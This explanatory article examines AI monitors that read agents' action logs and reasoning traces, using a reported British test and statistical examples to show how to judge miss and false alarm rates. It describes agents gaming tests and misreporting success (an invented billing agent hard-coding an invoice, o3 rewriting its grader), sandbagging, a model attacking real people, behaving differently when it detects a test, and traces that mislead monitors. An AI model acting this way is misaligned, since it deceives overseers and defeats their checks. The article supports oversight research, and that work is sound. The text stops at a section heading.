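# Should an AI monitor read the model's reasoning? The British test of November 2026 and how to judge such tests

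## What an AI monitor reads

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Because nobody can watch every step, developers use a second AI model, the monitor, to read a record of the agent's work. The monitor scores how likely the record is to contain a violation, which is something the agent did that its instructions or rules forbid. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026).

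The record a monitor reads can contain an action log and a reasoning trace. The action log contains the agent's commands and tool calls, the results that came back, and its final output. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before it acts or answers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that review the actions, the trace or both as common practice. In a British test of November 2026, a monitor missed 51% of violations when it read the full trace as well as the log, and 19% when it read only the log.

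Researchers use the word monitorability for how well such checking can work on a given system. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

### One task, two kinds of record

In an invented example, a company's billing program charges the wrong amount for February in leap years, so one of its automated tests fails. The company tells an agent to correct the calculation and forbids it to add code whose only purpose is to make the test pass. The agent works in four steps.

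| Step | Reasoning trace | Action log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The leap-year test fails. I should look at how the program counts days." | Command: open the billing file. Result: the text of the file. |
| 2 | "The program assumes 28 days. A proper correction touches four other files. The test only checks invoice 1047, so I can return the expected amount for that invoice." | Command: add a line that sets the total for invoice 1047. Result: file saved. |
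| 3 | "Now I should confirm that the test passes." | Command: run all tests. Result: 12 of 12 passed. |
| 4 | "Everything passes. I can write up the work." | Final report: "Corrected the leap-year fault. All tests pass." |

The violation is the edit in step 2, which appears in the action log. But a reader of the log has to infer what the new line is for, and it could look legitimate because billing programs sometimes include exceptions for a single customer. The purpose is written out in the trace. The final report is false, but neither its wording nor the test result would raise suspicion.

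Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a similar problem in which the tests pass and a reviewer looks over a short list of changes, but the record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered. Jarmak adds that in a large organisation's code, a reviewer lacks the necessary evidence unless the surrounding system records it. If the billing company's log noted only that a file had changed, without the text of the change, an action-only monitor (one that reads the log without the trace) would have almost no evidence for judging the change.

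A monitor normally also needs the task instruction, because without it the monitor has no record of what the company forbade. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists the prompt among the things a monitor may observe, along with the agent's actions, final output, reasoning and activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs).

The table shows full traces. Many developers withhold the full trace and release a summary, typically written by another model. A summary of step 2 might read "Checked how the program counts days and updated the billing file", which is accurate but omits the one sentence a monitor could use. A summary could also omit a sentence that would have misled the monitor, so a result from full traces can't be assumed to hold for summaries without a new test. Access also limits who can do the testing. For its comparison with other companies' models, OpenAI's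 *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* used three that give access to the full trace, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking.

### From a record to a flag

A monitor is often an ordinary language model. The developer gives it the rules and the record and instructs it to rate, say from 0 to 100, how likely the record is to contain a violation. The developer also sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any record that scores above it. If the billing record scores 62, it would be flagged at a threshold of 50 but not at 70. A flag may trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

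To measure how well this works, testers need records whose true status they already know. Suppose they have 100, of which 20 contain a violation, and the monitor's flags fall out like this:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No violation | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The miss rate is the share of violations that the monitor does not flag, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of records without violations that it flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%.

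Lowering the threshold moves records from the "no flag" column to the "flag" column in both rows. The same monitor might then catch 18 of the 20 violations and flag 24 of the 80 clean records, for a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 30%. It would be no better at telling violations from clean records, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

The two rates also don't show how often a flag is right, because that depends on how common violations are. In the table, 15 of 23 flags point to a real violation. If the same 20 violations were among 10,000 records, which is probably closer to ordinary use, a 10% false alarm rate would yield 998 false alarms beside the 15 correct flags. A human reviewer would then open about 68 records for each violation found. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work each flag creates. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak,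 Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where the system can easily discard a suspicious action and have the agent produce another.

A monitor that checks during the work can stop the next command, but it has only part of the record. The whole record is available only after the commands have run. In the billing case, a live monitor would have to judge the edit in step 2 before the agent reported that it had corrected the fault, whereas a later one could compare the edit with that report.

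Developers use both live monitoring and review after sessions end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) described a system that reviewed finished sessions, reading both tool use and reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. UK AISI added real-time monitoring after agents in one of its own cyber tests took action against real people outside the task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists this monitoring among the changes it made before resuming its highest-risk tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a later OpenAI system with several layers: probes that read activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

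### Why researchers expected reasoning to help

The agent writes its reasoning before it acts. In the billing case, it writes the sentence about invoice 1047 before it makes the edit, so a live monitor could respond before the file changes. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for reading traces because they can reveal harmful intent or flawed reasoning before an action takes place.

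Reasoning can also reveal a purpose that isn't clear from the action. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that action monitoring observes only what a model does, and the 25 experts interviewed for the underlying report disagreed about whether that will be enough to prevent harm. OpenAI found that monitoring actions and outputs alone did far worse than monitoring the reasoning trace, and that longer traces made models easier to monitor. This need not conflict with the British result, because OpenAI compared the trace with the actions, while the British test added the trace to a log that the monitor already had.

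Korbak and colleagues made the fullest case for reading traces in a position paper published in July 2025. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, UK AISI and several universities and research groups, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among those who endorsed the paper. The paper gives two reasons why a trace might expose misbehaviour.

One is necessity, because a model cannot do hard enough tasks without writing down its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes something and then reads it. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The paper says that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that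 requires planning ahead, probably need reasoning of this length.

The other reason is propensity, models' tendency to reason in writing even when the task does not require it. Models that exploited a flaw in their training, or followed instructions planted on a web page, often wrote in their traces that they were doing so. One of the paper's examples reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. Training helps to explain this. Developers of reasoning models have mostly rewarded the final result and not the trace, so a trace may retain signs of intent that training removes from the model's answers.

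The paper that gives these two reasons also acknowledges their limits. When a task requires written reasoning, some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part could still be missing. Some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning, and when a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down, a clean trace is weak evidence that the model is safe. A later paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), goes further and argues that monitoring failures occur whether or not the task requires written reasoning.

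The paper's subtitle calls the opportunity "new and fragile", and the authors identify several ways in which developers could lose it:

- Much more training on results alone could let traces drift away from readable English.
- Rewarding a trace for its style, brevity or harmlessness could make it a less accurate account of how the model reached its decision.
- Training that targets only the final answer can still shape the trace indirectly, since the same network writes both.
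- New designs might reason entirely in internal numbers, with no text to read.

The same worry applies to the choice between publishing full traces and publishing summaries. If developers published full traces, users could report problems they noticed, but developers would be under pressure to train the traces to look safe. The paper made no recommendation either way, but it urged developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

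Evidence from late 2026 suggests the warning was sound. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control what they write when they do. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Taylor and colleagues, reporting on UK AISI's tests of models before release, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

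### Is the trace accurate, and does the monitor judge it well?

Reading a trace can fail in two ways. The trace may omit what influenced the model, or the monitor may reach the wrong verdict even when the trace includes it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what influenced the model's answer or action. If the billing agent had written only "The day count needs a correction" before adding its line for invoice 1047, no monitor could have found the motive in that trace. Anthropic researchers have used hint tests to show that such omissions occur. In these tests, researchers put a clue in a question and check whether a model that used the clue mentions it.

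A monitor can misjudge a record even when the trace is faithful. Suppose instead that the agent had written "Invoice 1047 is the only leap-year invoice on file, so a rule for that invoice is enough", and that this was its actual reason. The trace would be faithful, but the edit would still break the company's rule. A monitor that accepted the reason might give the record a low score.

Both problems can arise in the same real case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident in UK AISI's cyber tests in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that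 an attack would harm real people. It is therefore unclear how much the written justifications influenced its actions. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring more difficult.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) argues that monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor's set-up, and recommends work on the model because a better monitor cannot recover information that the trace never contained. The British result suggests working on the monitor, which had the action log both with and without the trace and would have done better by ignoring the trace.

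## The British test and how to measure what a monitor misses

At the British test's miss rates of 19% and 51%, the monitor would catch 81 of every 100 violations with the action log alone and 49 with the log and the full trace. Adding the trace would make it miss 32 more, about two in every five of those it would catch with the log alone.

These percentages show that the monitor flagged fewer violations when it had the trace. Whether it also became worse at telling violations from clean records depends on details that the percentages don't include. The missing information includes the false alarm rates, the number of violations, the rule that defined a violation, what the agent, monitor and tasks were, and the testers' own explanation of the gap. The percentages also don't establish who ran the test. UK AISI published related work in the same weeks, but that isn't enough reason to credit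 it.

Counting what a monitor catches is still the right way to judge it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a paper on what AI developers should publish, calls the monitor's detection rate the bottom-line indicator, because a model's reasoning traces can score well on every measure of quality while the monitor misses harmful behaviour.

Keith Klain's *Confidently Incorrect* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's incident report, describes an even larger drop in the company's review of more than 140,000 transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when given Claude's reasoning, and about 50% when given only the tool calls and results. But a 50% flag rate means a 50% miss rate only if every action was a violation. If half the actions were violations, a monitor that flagged 50% might have caught all of them or none. To calculate a miss rate, testers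 need to know which actions were violations.

### Why a miss rate needs a false alarm rate

Without the false alarm rates, we can't tell whether the difference between the two British miss rates means that the monitor got worse or that its threshold for raising a flag rose.

Suppose a developer has 10,100 records, 100 of which contain a violation. The numbers of violations caught below match the percentages from the British test, but the false alarm rates are invented.

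| | Log alone | Log and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 81 | 49 |
| Violations missed | 19 | 51 |
| False alarm rate (invented) | 2% | 0.5% |
| False alarms among 10,000 clean records | 200 | 50 |
| Total flags | 281 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 49% |
| Records opened per violation found | 3.5 | 2.0 |

At these rates, which version is better depends on how much harm a missed violation could do. The monitor that reads only the log finds 32 more violations but raises 150 more false alarms, or about five unnecessary reviews for each additional violation found. Those reviews are worthwhile if a missed violation could delete a customer's database, but perhaps not if it would only leave an untidy file.

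Reviewers' time also matters. A team that could open only 99 records would find 49 violations with the version that includes the trace. If it picked 99 at random from the log-only version's 281 flags, it would find about 29. It would find more by opening the 99 with the highest scores, but miss rates don't show how many more.

Other false alarm rates would change the verdict. If both versions wrongly flagged 2% of clean records, the version with the trace would catch 49 violations and raise 200 false alarms, and nobody would have a reason to prefer it. At 5% it would raise 500 false alarms and still catch fewer violations. All of these cases fit the British miss rates.

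*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives a real example of a monitor with few false alarms and many misses. In one experiment, the violation was an answer over the task's word limit, and the monitor looked for signs of this in the trace. For all three agents, it flagged almost none of the clean records but missed many of the overlong answers. Lowering the threshold may improve such a monitor, since it has hardly any false alarms.

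The same paper uses a score based on the product of the share of violations caught and the share of clean records left unflagged. In the invented example, the product is 0.81 × 0.98, or 0.79, for the log alone and 0.49 × 0.995, or 0.49, for the log and trace. A monitor can't do well on this score by flagging everything or nothing. However, the score doesn't depend on how rare violations are, so the 150 additional false alarms barely affect it, although a reviewer would notice them.

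Both rates also depend on whether the testers count actions or sessions. Suppose a monitor judges each action separately and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions. In a session of 200 harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the errors are independent. In practice, the same misunderstanding may cause several false alarms in one session, which would lower the figure.

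### When added text lowers every score

If the trace makes an agent's work sound more reasonable in general, the scores for both violations and clean records could fall together. In this invented example, each score falls by 20 points.

| Record | True status | Score, log alone | Score, log and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violation | 90 | 70 |
| B | Violation | 75 | 55 |
| C | Violation | 64 | 44 |
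| D | Clean | 55 | 35 |
| E | Violation | 46 | 26 |
| F | Clean | 41 | 21 |
| G | Clean | 33 | 13 |
| H | Clean | 24 | 4 |

With the threshold at 50, the monitor that reads the log flags A, B, C and D. It misses one of the four violations and raises one false alarm. With the trace added and the threshold still at 50, it flags only A and B. It now misses two of the four violations, so its miss rate rises from 25% to 50%, but it raises no false alarms.

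Yet the order of the records has not changed. If the developer sets the threshold for the second version to 30, the monitor again flags A, B, C and D, including the violation it had missed. The trace did not damage the monitor's ability to tell violations from clean records.

A fixed threshold can hide an improvement. If the trace led the monitor to score all four violations between 40 and 48 and all four clean records below 20, the monitor would separate the two groups perfectly but miss every violation at a threshold of 50.

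The loss is more serious when the order of the scores changes. Suppose the trace contained a persuasive excuse for record B, and B's score fell from 75 to 15 while the other scores stayed at their log-only values. To catch B, the developer would have to set the threshold below 15, but the monitor would then flag all four clean records too, so no threshold would restore the original result.

Researchers often measure the ordering with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen clean record, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. The table has 16 pairs of a violation and a clean record. The violation scores higher in 15 of them, all except E against D, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94, in both columns.

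AUROC would show whether the British monitor's ordering got worse, but it is not enough for deciding what to deploy. It averages over every possible threshold, including those that produce more false alarms than any review team could handle. Two monitors can have the same AUROC while one catches far more violations at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### Comparing the two versions fairly

To compare the two versions fairly, testers give each its own threshold, set so that both have the same false alarm rate. They first score a set of clean records twice, once with the log alone and once with the log and trace. With 2,000 clean records and a target of 1%, they place each version's threshold so that 20 records score above it. They then apply both thresholds to a fresh set of records and compare the miss rates.

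The separate set matters because a threshold chosen on the test records will fit chance features of those records. The set also has to be large. With 100 clean records, a 1% false alarm rate is a single false alarm. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on 300 clean records, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. Tied scores can also limit which false alarm rates are possible. If 40 clean records all score 70, a threshold will flag either all 40 or none of them.

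Testing at one false alarm rate may not show which version of a monitor is better, because the version that misses less at 5% could miss more at 0.5%. Testers can report miss rates at several false alarm rates, so a developer can use the result for the rate its reviewers could handle. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), a study of AI models as auditors of agent records, reported catches at a false alarm rate of 5%. This lets readers compare auditors without wondering whether one caught more simply because it raised more flags.

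Both versions should also cover the same records, but some monitors don't return a score for every record. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that game their tests, five monitor models scored between 908 and 936 records each. Hall and Thompson tried to include two further Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to audit. If a monitor refused more often when it saw the trace, and the testers dropped those records, the two versions would be scored on different records. If the testers counted refusals as "no flag", the miss rate would rise even if the monitor's judgement were no worse.

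*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows how much a monitor's miss rate can depend on how UNKNOWN results are counted. The paper's monitor can return UNKNOWN instead of deciding. On 120 violations, it raised 107 correct alerts, missed seven and returned UNKNOWN for six. If an UNKNOWN blocks the action, as in the paper's replay experiment, 7 of the 120 violations (5.8%) get through. If the system lets the action proceed, 13 (10.8%) get through.

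The log can also differ between tests. That monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several actions when it had complete observations, but only 51 when it had partial ones, so the share it missed rose from 14% to 36%. It saw no reasoning trace in either case. The gap a test measures therefore depends on how thorough the log-only monitor's log is, which is another reason to want the exact record from the British test.

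### Whether the gap could be chance

A miss rate measured on a sample has a margin of error. If the British test had used 100 violations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 28% for the log alone and from about 41% to 61% for the log and trace. These ranges don't overlap, so chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

The two percentages put a lower limit on the number of violations. If both versions covered the same violations and the monitor judged each one once, the smallest number of violations that could give both 19% and 51% after rounding is 37, with 7 misses with the log alone and 19 with the log and trace. Even then, the intervals would be about 10% to 34% and 36% to 67%, which come close but don't overlap. So the gap is probably real for the kind of records in the test, if the violations were independent.

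That condition often fails. Ten violations from one task may share the same files, the same temptation and much the same excuse, so a monitor that misreads one may misread all ten. Ten such violations then provide much less information than ten from different tasks.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling. Its records came from ten research experiments, so the researchers drew 4,000 random samples of whole experiments, in which some experiments could appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculated the results for each sample and took their 95% intervals from the spread. Testers could resample tasks in the same way when they compare a monitor with and without the trace.

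Because the comparison uses the same records twice, the most important interval is the one around the difference. *RH-Detect* reports such intervals. For the monitor GPT-5 Nano, one change in test conditions produced a difference of −0.228 (interval −0.265 to −0.193), and another produced a difference of 0.000 (interval −0.030 to +0.028). The first change clearly had an effect, while any effect of the second was probably small.

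Using the same records also lets testers see which violations one version of the monitor caught and the other missed. The British figures give a net loss of 32 catches per 100 violations when the monitor reads the trace. The monitor might have lost 32 catches and gained none, or it might have lost 51 and gained 19, which would mean that the trace exposed every violation the log-only monitor had missed. The difference matters to developers because combining the two monitors could help a great deal in the second case. The miss rates and their intervals can't distinguish the two cases, so testers need to publish the results for each record, or at least a count of the violations that only one version caught.

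### Deciding what counts as a violation

Testers can count misses only if they have a list of the true violations. That list is easy to make for some rules, such as a word limit, which a program can check by counting the words in an answer. Most rules for agents need more judgement, and definitions of a violation vary widely.

In its own cybersecurity tests, UK AISI classes behaviour as cheating when a model leaves the task's defined scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *RH-Detect* gives its monitors a much wider description, which includes tampering with tests, flattering the evaluator and deliberately underperforming. It instructs the monitor to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the user is to want to see the case flagged. An agent that praised its evaluator too warmly might count as a violation under *RH-Detect*'s description but not under UK AISI's. The same monitor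 could easily have a miss rate of 19% under one definition and 40% under the other.

When a test compares records with and without the trace, labels made from the action log alone are biased against the version with the trace. In the earlier billing example, a labeller who read only the log might take the line for invoice 1047 to be a legitimate exception and mark the record as clean. If a monitor then found the agent's stated purpose in the trace and correctly flagged the record, the test would count that flag as a false alarm.

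Labellers who read the trace can also go wrong in the other direction, by accepting an excuse that misleads the monitor too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a similar case. An automated grader had marked some of the model's work as cheating. After skimming what the model had written, peralice suspected that bugs in the grader had produced false positives. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that materially affected what the solutions did. If the first impression had become the official label, a monitor that caught the cheating would have scored worse than one that missed it.

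The best protection is probably to label each record from evidence outside both the log and the trace where possible, for example by running the agent's code and inspecting the files it left. Otherwise, two people could label each record separately, one with the trace and one without, and a third could settle disagreements. The share of records the first two labelled differently would also be worth publishing.

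Labelling errors matter most at low false alarm rates. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 supposedly clean records contain violations the labellers missed. A perfect monitor would flag all 50, and the testers would record a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the same as for the trace-reading monitor in the invented example. Below that level, the recorded rate would reflect the labellers' errors as much as the monitor's. It is therefore worth checking a sample of the "false alarms" by hand before counting them against a monitor.

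### Where test records come from

Records of violations from ordinary use would be the most realistic material, but they are scarce. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of them. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. At that rate, a tester would have to collect and search about 5,000 sessions to find 100 such violations.

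The way testers find violations can distort the measured miss rate. If they use one monitor to find violations and then measure how many of them a similar monitor catches, violations that both miss are never counted, so the miss rate comes out too low. UK AISI used an automated monitor that read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions when it studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests. That is a practical way to survey many records, but in a comparison like the British one, labels from such a monitor would favour whichever version most resembled it.

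Before deployment there may be no real violations. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (November 2026) explains that developers then use synthetic records, which are fabricated examples of an agent causing harm. The study found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the testers had produced the records. UK AISI considers it a difficult, unsolved problem to show that synthetic records resemble harmful activity in deployment.

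Synthetic records raise an extra problem when the trace is under test. Hall and Thompson describe how researchers typically produce examples of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. The researchers instruct a model to sabotage its task, then edit the instruction out of its reasoning. The resulting actions may look much like those of an agent that underperformed without being told to. The trace is less likely to be realistic, because a model following an instruction may produce different reasoning and the researchers have removed part of the text. A miss rate measured on the log alone might therefore predict the miss rate in real use better than one measured on the log and trace. If the British test used records of this kind, some of the 32-point gap could come from how the testers made the traces.

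Testers can avoid the instruction by putting an agent in a situation where cheating is possible and seeing whether it cheats, but the agent may behave differently in a test. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect holds up, newer models will commit fewer violations in environments that look like tests than in ordinary use, and perhaps different kinds.

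None of these sources is good enough alone. A developer could use synthetic records to get enough violations for a narrow interval, and a smaller set of records from real use to check that the same version does better on both.

### The load on human reviewers

Someone has to deal with the flags, and there is already more material than people can read. Hall and Thompson begin with an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, into a hack of Hugging Face that involved a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and their message board left about 1.2 million file fragments. METR had AI models do much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000, and warned that the models may have made errors it didn't catch.

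Hall and Thompson tested how reliable such readers are on a collection of agent records that METR had assembled and human reviewers had partly labelled in 2025. They reran METR's tests with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second set of records showing risky behaviour by agents working for ordinary users.

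At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a benchmark task) and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded its work so that the work always passed, and described this in its trace.

Even an auditor with those good results can raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where violations are rare. Suppose an auditor with the sandbagging figures reads 10,000 sessions, and 2% contain a violation, the rate Zhang found for misrepresented success. It catches 160 of the 200 violations and raises 490 false alarms among the 9,800 clean sessions, so only about a quarter of its 650 flags are right. If a person needs 20 minutes to clear each false alarm, clearing them all takes 163 hours. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False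 Alarms*, a news summary, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio is somewhat better than in the invented case, but most flags are still wrong.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The estimate is possible because known error rates can be subtracted out:

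share of violations = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 6.5% of sessions, so the formula gives (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2%, which is correct. The formula works without anyone knowing which flags were right. But when violations are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the rate in real use were 6% instead of 5%, the same 6.5% of sessions flagged would mean that only 0.7% contained a violation. So even this use depends on measuring the false alarm rate precisely, on records like those the auditor will read.

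Human review may also lose some of the violations that the monitor catches. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors with AI assistance rated how likely each of 22 records was to contain sabotage. Their AUROC over 104 audits was 0.588, not far above chance, while GPT-6 Astra reached 0.743 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.731. The human auditors were also worse than Fable 5.1 at identifying what the sabotage was. With half credit for partial answers, they scored 21.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 37.1%. Sabotaged research is probably harder to judge than most agent work, so these figures may not be typical, but they are a reason to doubt that human review can be relied on to correct the monitor's mistakes.

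Better presentation helps somewhat. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested an approval screen designed around the consequences of an agent's actions. Participants using this screen mistakenly approved 22 of 80 violations that built up over several actions, compared with 29 of 80 for those using the comparison screen. If reviewers mistakenly cleared a monitor's correct flags at the lower of these two rates, the 81 catches in the British log-only figures would shrink to about 59. The system would then miss 41% of violations, although the monitor alone missed only 19%.

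## Finding out why added reasoning misleads a monitor

A trace could cause a monitor to miss a violation in at least four ways, which the billing example illustrates. The agent might argue in its trace that a rule for invoice 1047 is good enough, and the monitor might accept the argument. The agent might write that the fault is corrected, and the monitor might accept this without checking the edit. The trace might contain thousands of lines about counting days, and the monitor might overlook the edit as a result. Or the agent might state its purpose plainly, and the monitor might not recognise what the statement means.

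Cutting excuses out of traces would help with the first problem but do little good if the real trouble is their length.

### The monitor accepts a justification

In *CoT Red-Handed*, a NeurIPS 2025 conference paper, Arnav, Helm-Burger and colleagues found that misleading rationalisations in traces made monitors less likely to detect obvious sabotage. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes a related failure. When the monitor missed violations, it had judged the agent's reasoning to be in line with the developers' stated intent.

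Agents also produce this kind of material in ordinary-looking work. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rule violations in realistic work settings, used an automated judge to read 178 violations by persistent agents. In 75% of them, the agent had weighed the conflict with the rule in writing. But agents without persistence that stopped instead of breaking the rule had done the same in 61% of cases. A monitor that treated all such passages as suspicious would raise many false alarms, because an agent can weigh a conflict without excusing a violation. The monitor has to judge whether the agent's reasons are sound, which is harder than noticing that the agent gave reasons.

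*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that more elaborate traces pushed AI overseers towards rejection, contrary to the common worry that detailed traces make them gullible. The study collected 4,551 judgements from five overseers on 19 compliance tasks, varying only the detail of the trace and the labelling of the evidence. With more elaborate traces, the susceptible overseers raised more false alarms. When the evidence carried no labels linking it to the options, about 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that evidence could not be matched to its option.

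A monitor that reacted this way would miss fewer violations when it saw the trace, the opposite of the British result. The traces in that study listed the steps a model claimed to have taken, which may leave less room for persuasion than an agent's reasoning as it decides what to do. Still, the study makes it unlikely that a monitor trusts a trace just because it is detailed. If justifications mislead the monitor, the cause is probably what the agent argues, and testers can check this by removing the arguments and keeping the rest of the trace.

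### The monitor follows a stated conclusion

A justification gives a reason why an action is acceptable, whereas a conclusion, such as "The leap-year fault is corrected", only asserts a result. A monitor may still interpret everything before the conclusion as if that result were true.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied this in physics, where experts can identify the step at which an argument goes wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, in numbered steps, producing 237 traces. Physicists annotated 174 of them and AI models debated all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing the source of each proposed label. In the final labels, 130 traces were sound, 83 contained an error and reached a wrong answer, and 24 contained an error but still reached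 the right answer. Those 24 most resemble cases where an agent commits a violation but its output looks acceptable.

Eight monitor models judged whether each trace contained an error, first without the correct answer and then with an answer described as known to be correct. The instructions warned that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. The monitors' average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796 when they had the answer. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: faulty traces flagged and sound traces left alone.)

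That large gain came from the traces with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points, so it does not show that the monitors got better at checking reasoning. On the 24 traces with a right answer and a hidden error, the share flagged fell by 8 points, with an interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888, well above the average monitor.

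In the next experiment, seven of the monitors reread the same reasoning traces, and the researchers changed only the answer they presented as correct.

| Traces | Answer presented as correct | Compared with | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 with an error and a wrong answer | The trace's own wrong answer | The true answer | −66 points |
| 82 with an error and a wrong answer | The trace's own wrong answer | No answer | −39 points |
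| 50 sound traces | A wrong answer from another model | The true answer | +58 points |

In the comparisons with the true answer, all seven monitors moved in the same direction. The 95% intervals were 60 to 71 points for the fall on faulty traces and 45 to 70 points for the rise on sound ones. The most striking result is in the middle row, where monitors given a false but agreeable answer did worse than monitors given no answer.

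The false answer also made monitors pass traces in which they had already found the error. In 177 cases, a monitor without the answer had picked out the step where the reasoning first went wrong. The same monitor passed 2 of those traces when given the true answer and 98 when given the matching false one.

Better monitors were no less easily misled. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty traces when they were shown without an answer, but 19% when they were shown with the matching false answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

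A monitor can reasonably trust an answer described as correct, and in the physics study the misleading information came from the testers. An agent's trace comes with no assurance that its answer is correct. The study came closer to this situation in another condition, where the monitors received the true answer as an unverified candidate and were told not to trust it. Their balanced accuracy was 0.712, roughly midway between the other two conditions, so even an unendorsed answer influenced them. This result does not measure how much an agent's own claim of success would sway a monitor. The errors were also ordinary mistakes, and the mistake undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24 traces with a right answer.

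The finding is also hard to apply to the British test because an action log normally includes the agent's final report, so a monitor that reads only the log has already seen a conclusion. In the billing example, the agent reports that the fault is corrected and all tests pass. For the finding to apply, the trace would have to add something to that claim, perhaps by repeating it after every step. Researchers could test this by removing only the agent's statements that the work is correct, leaving the actions and the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

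### Length buries the evidence

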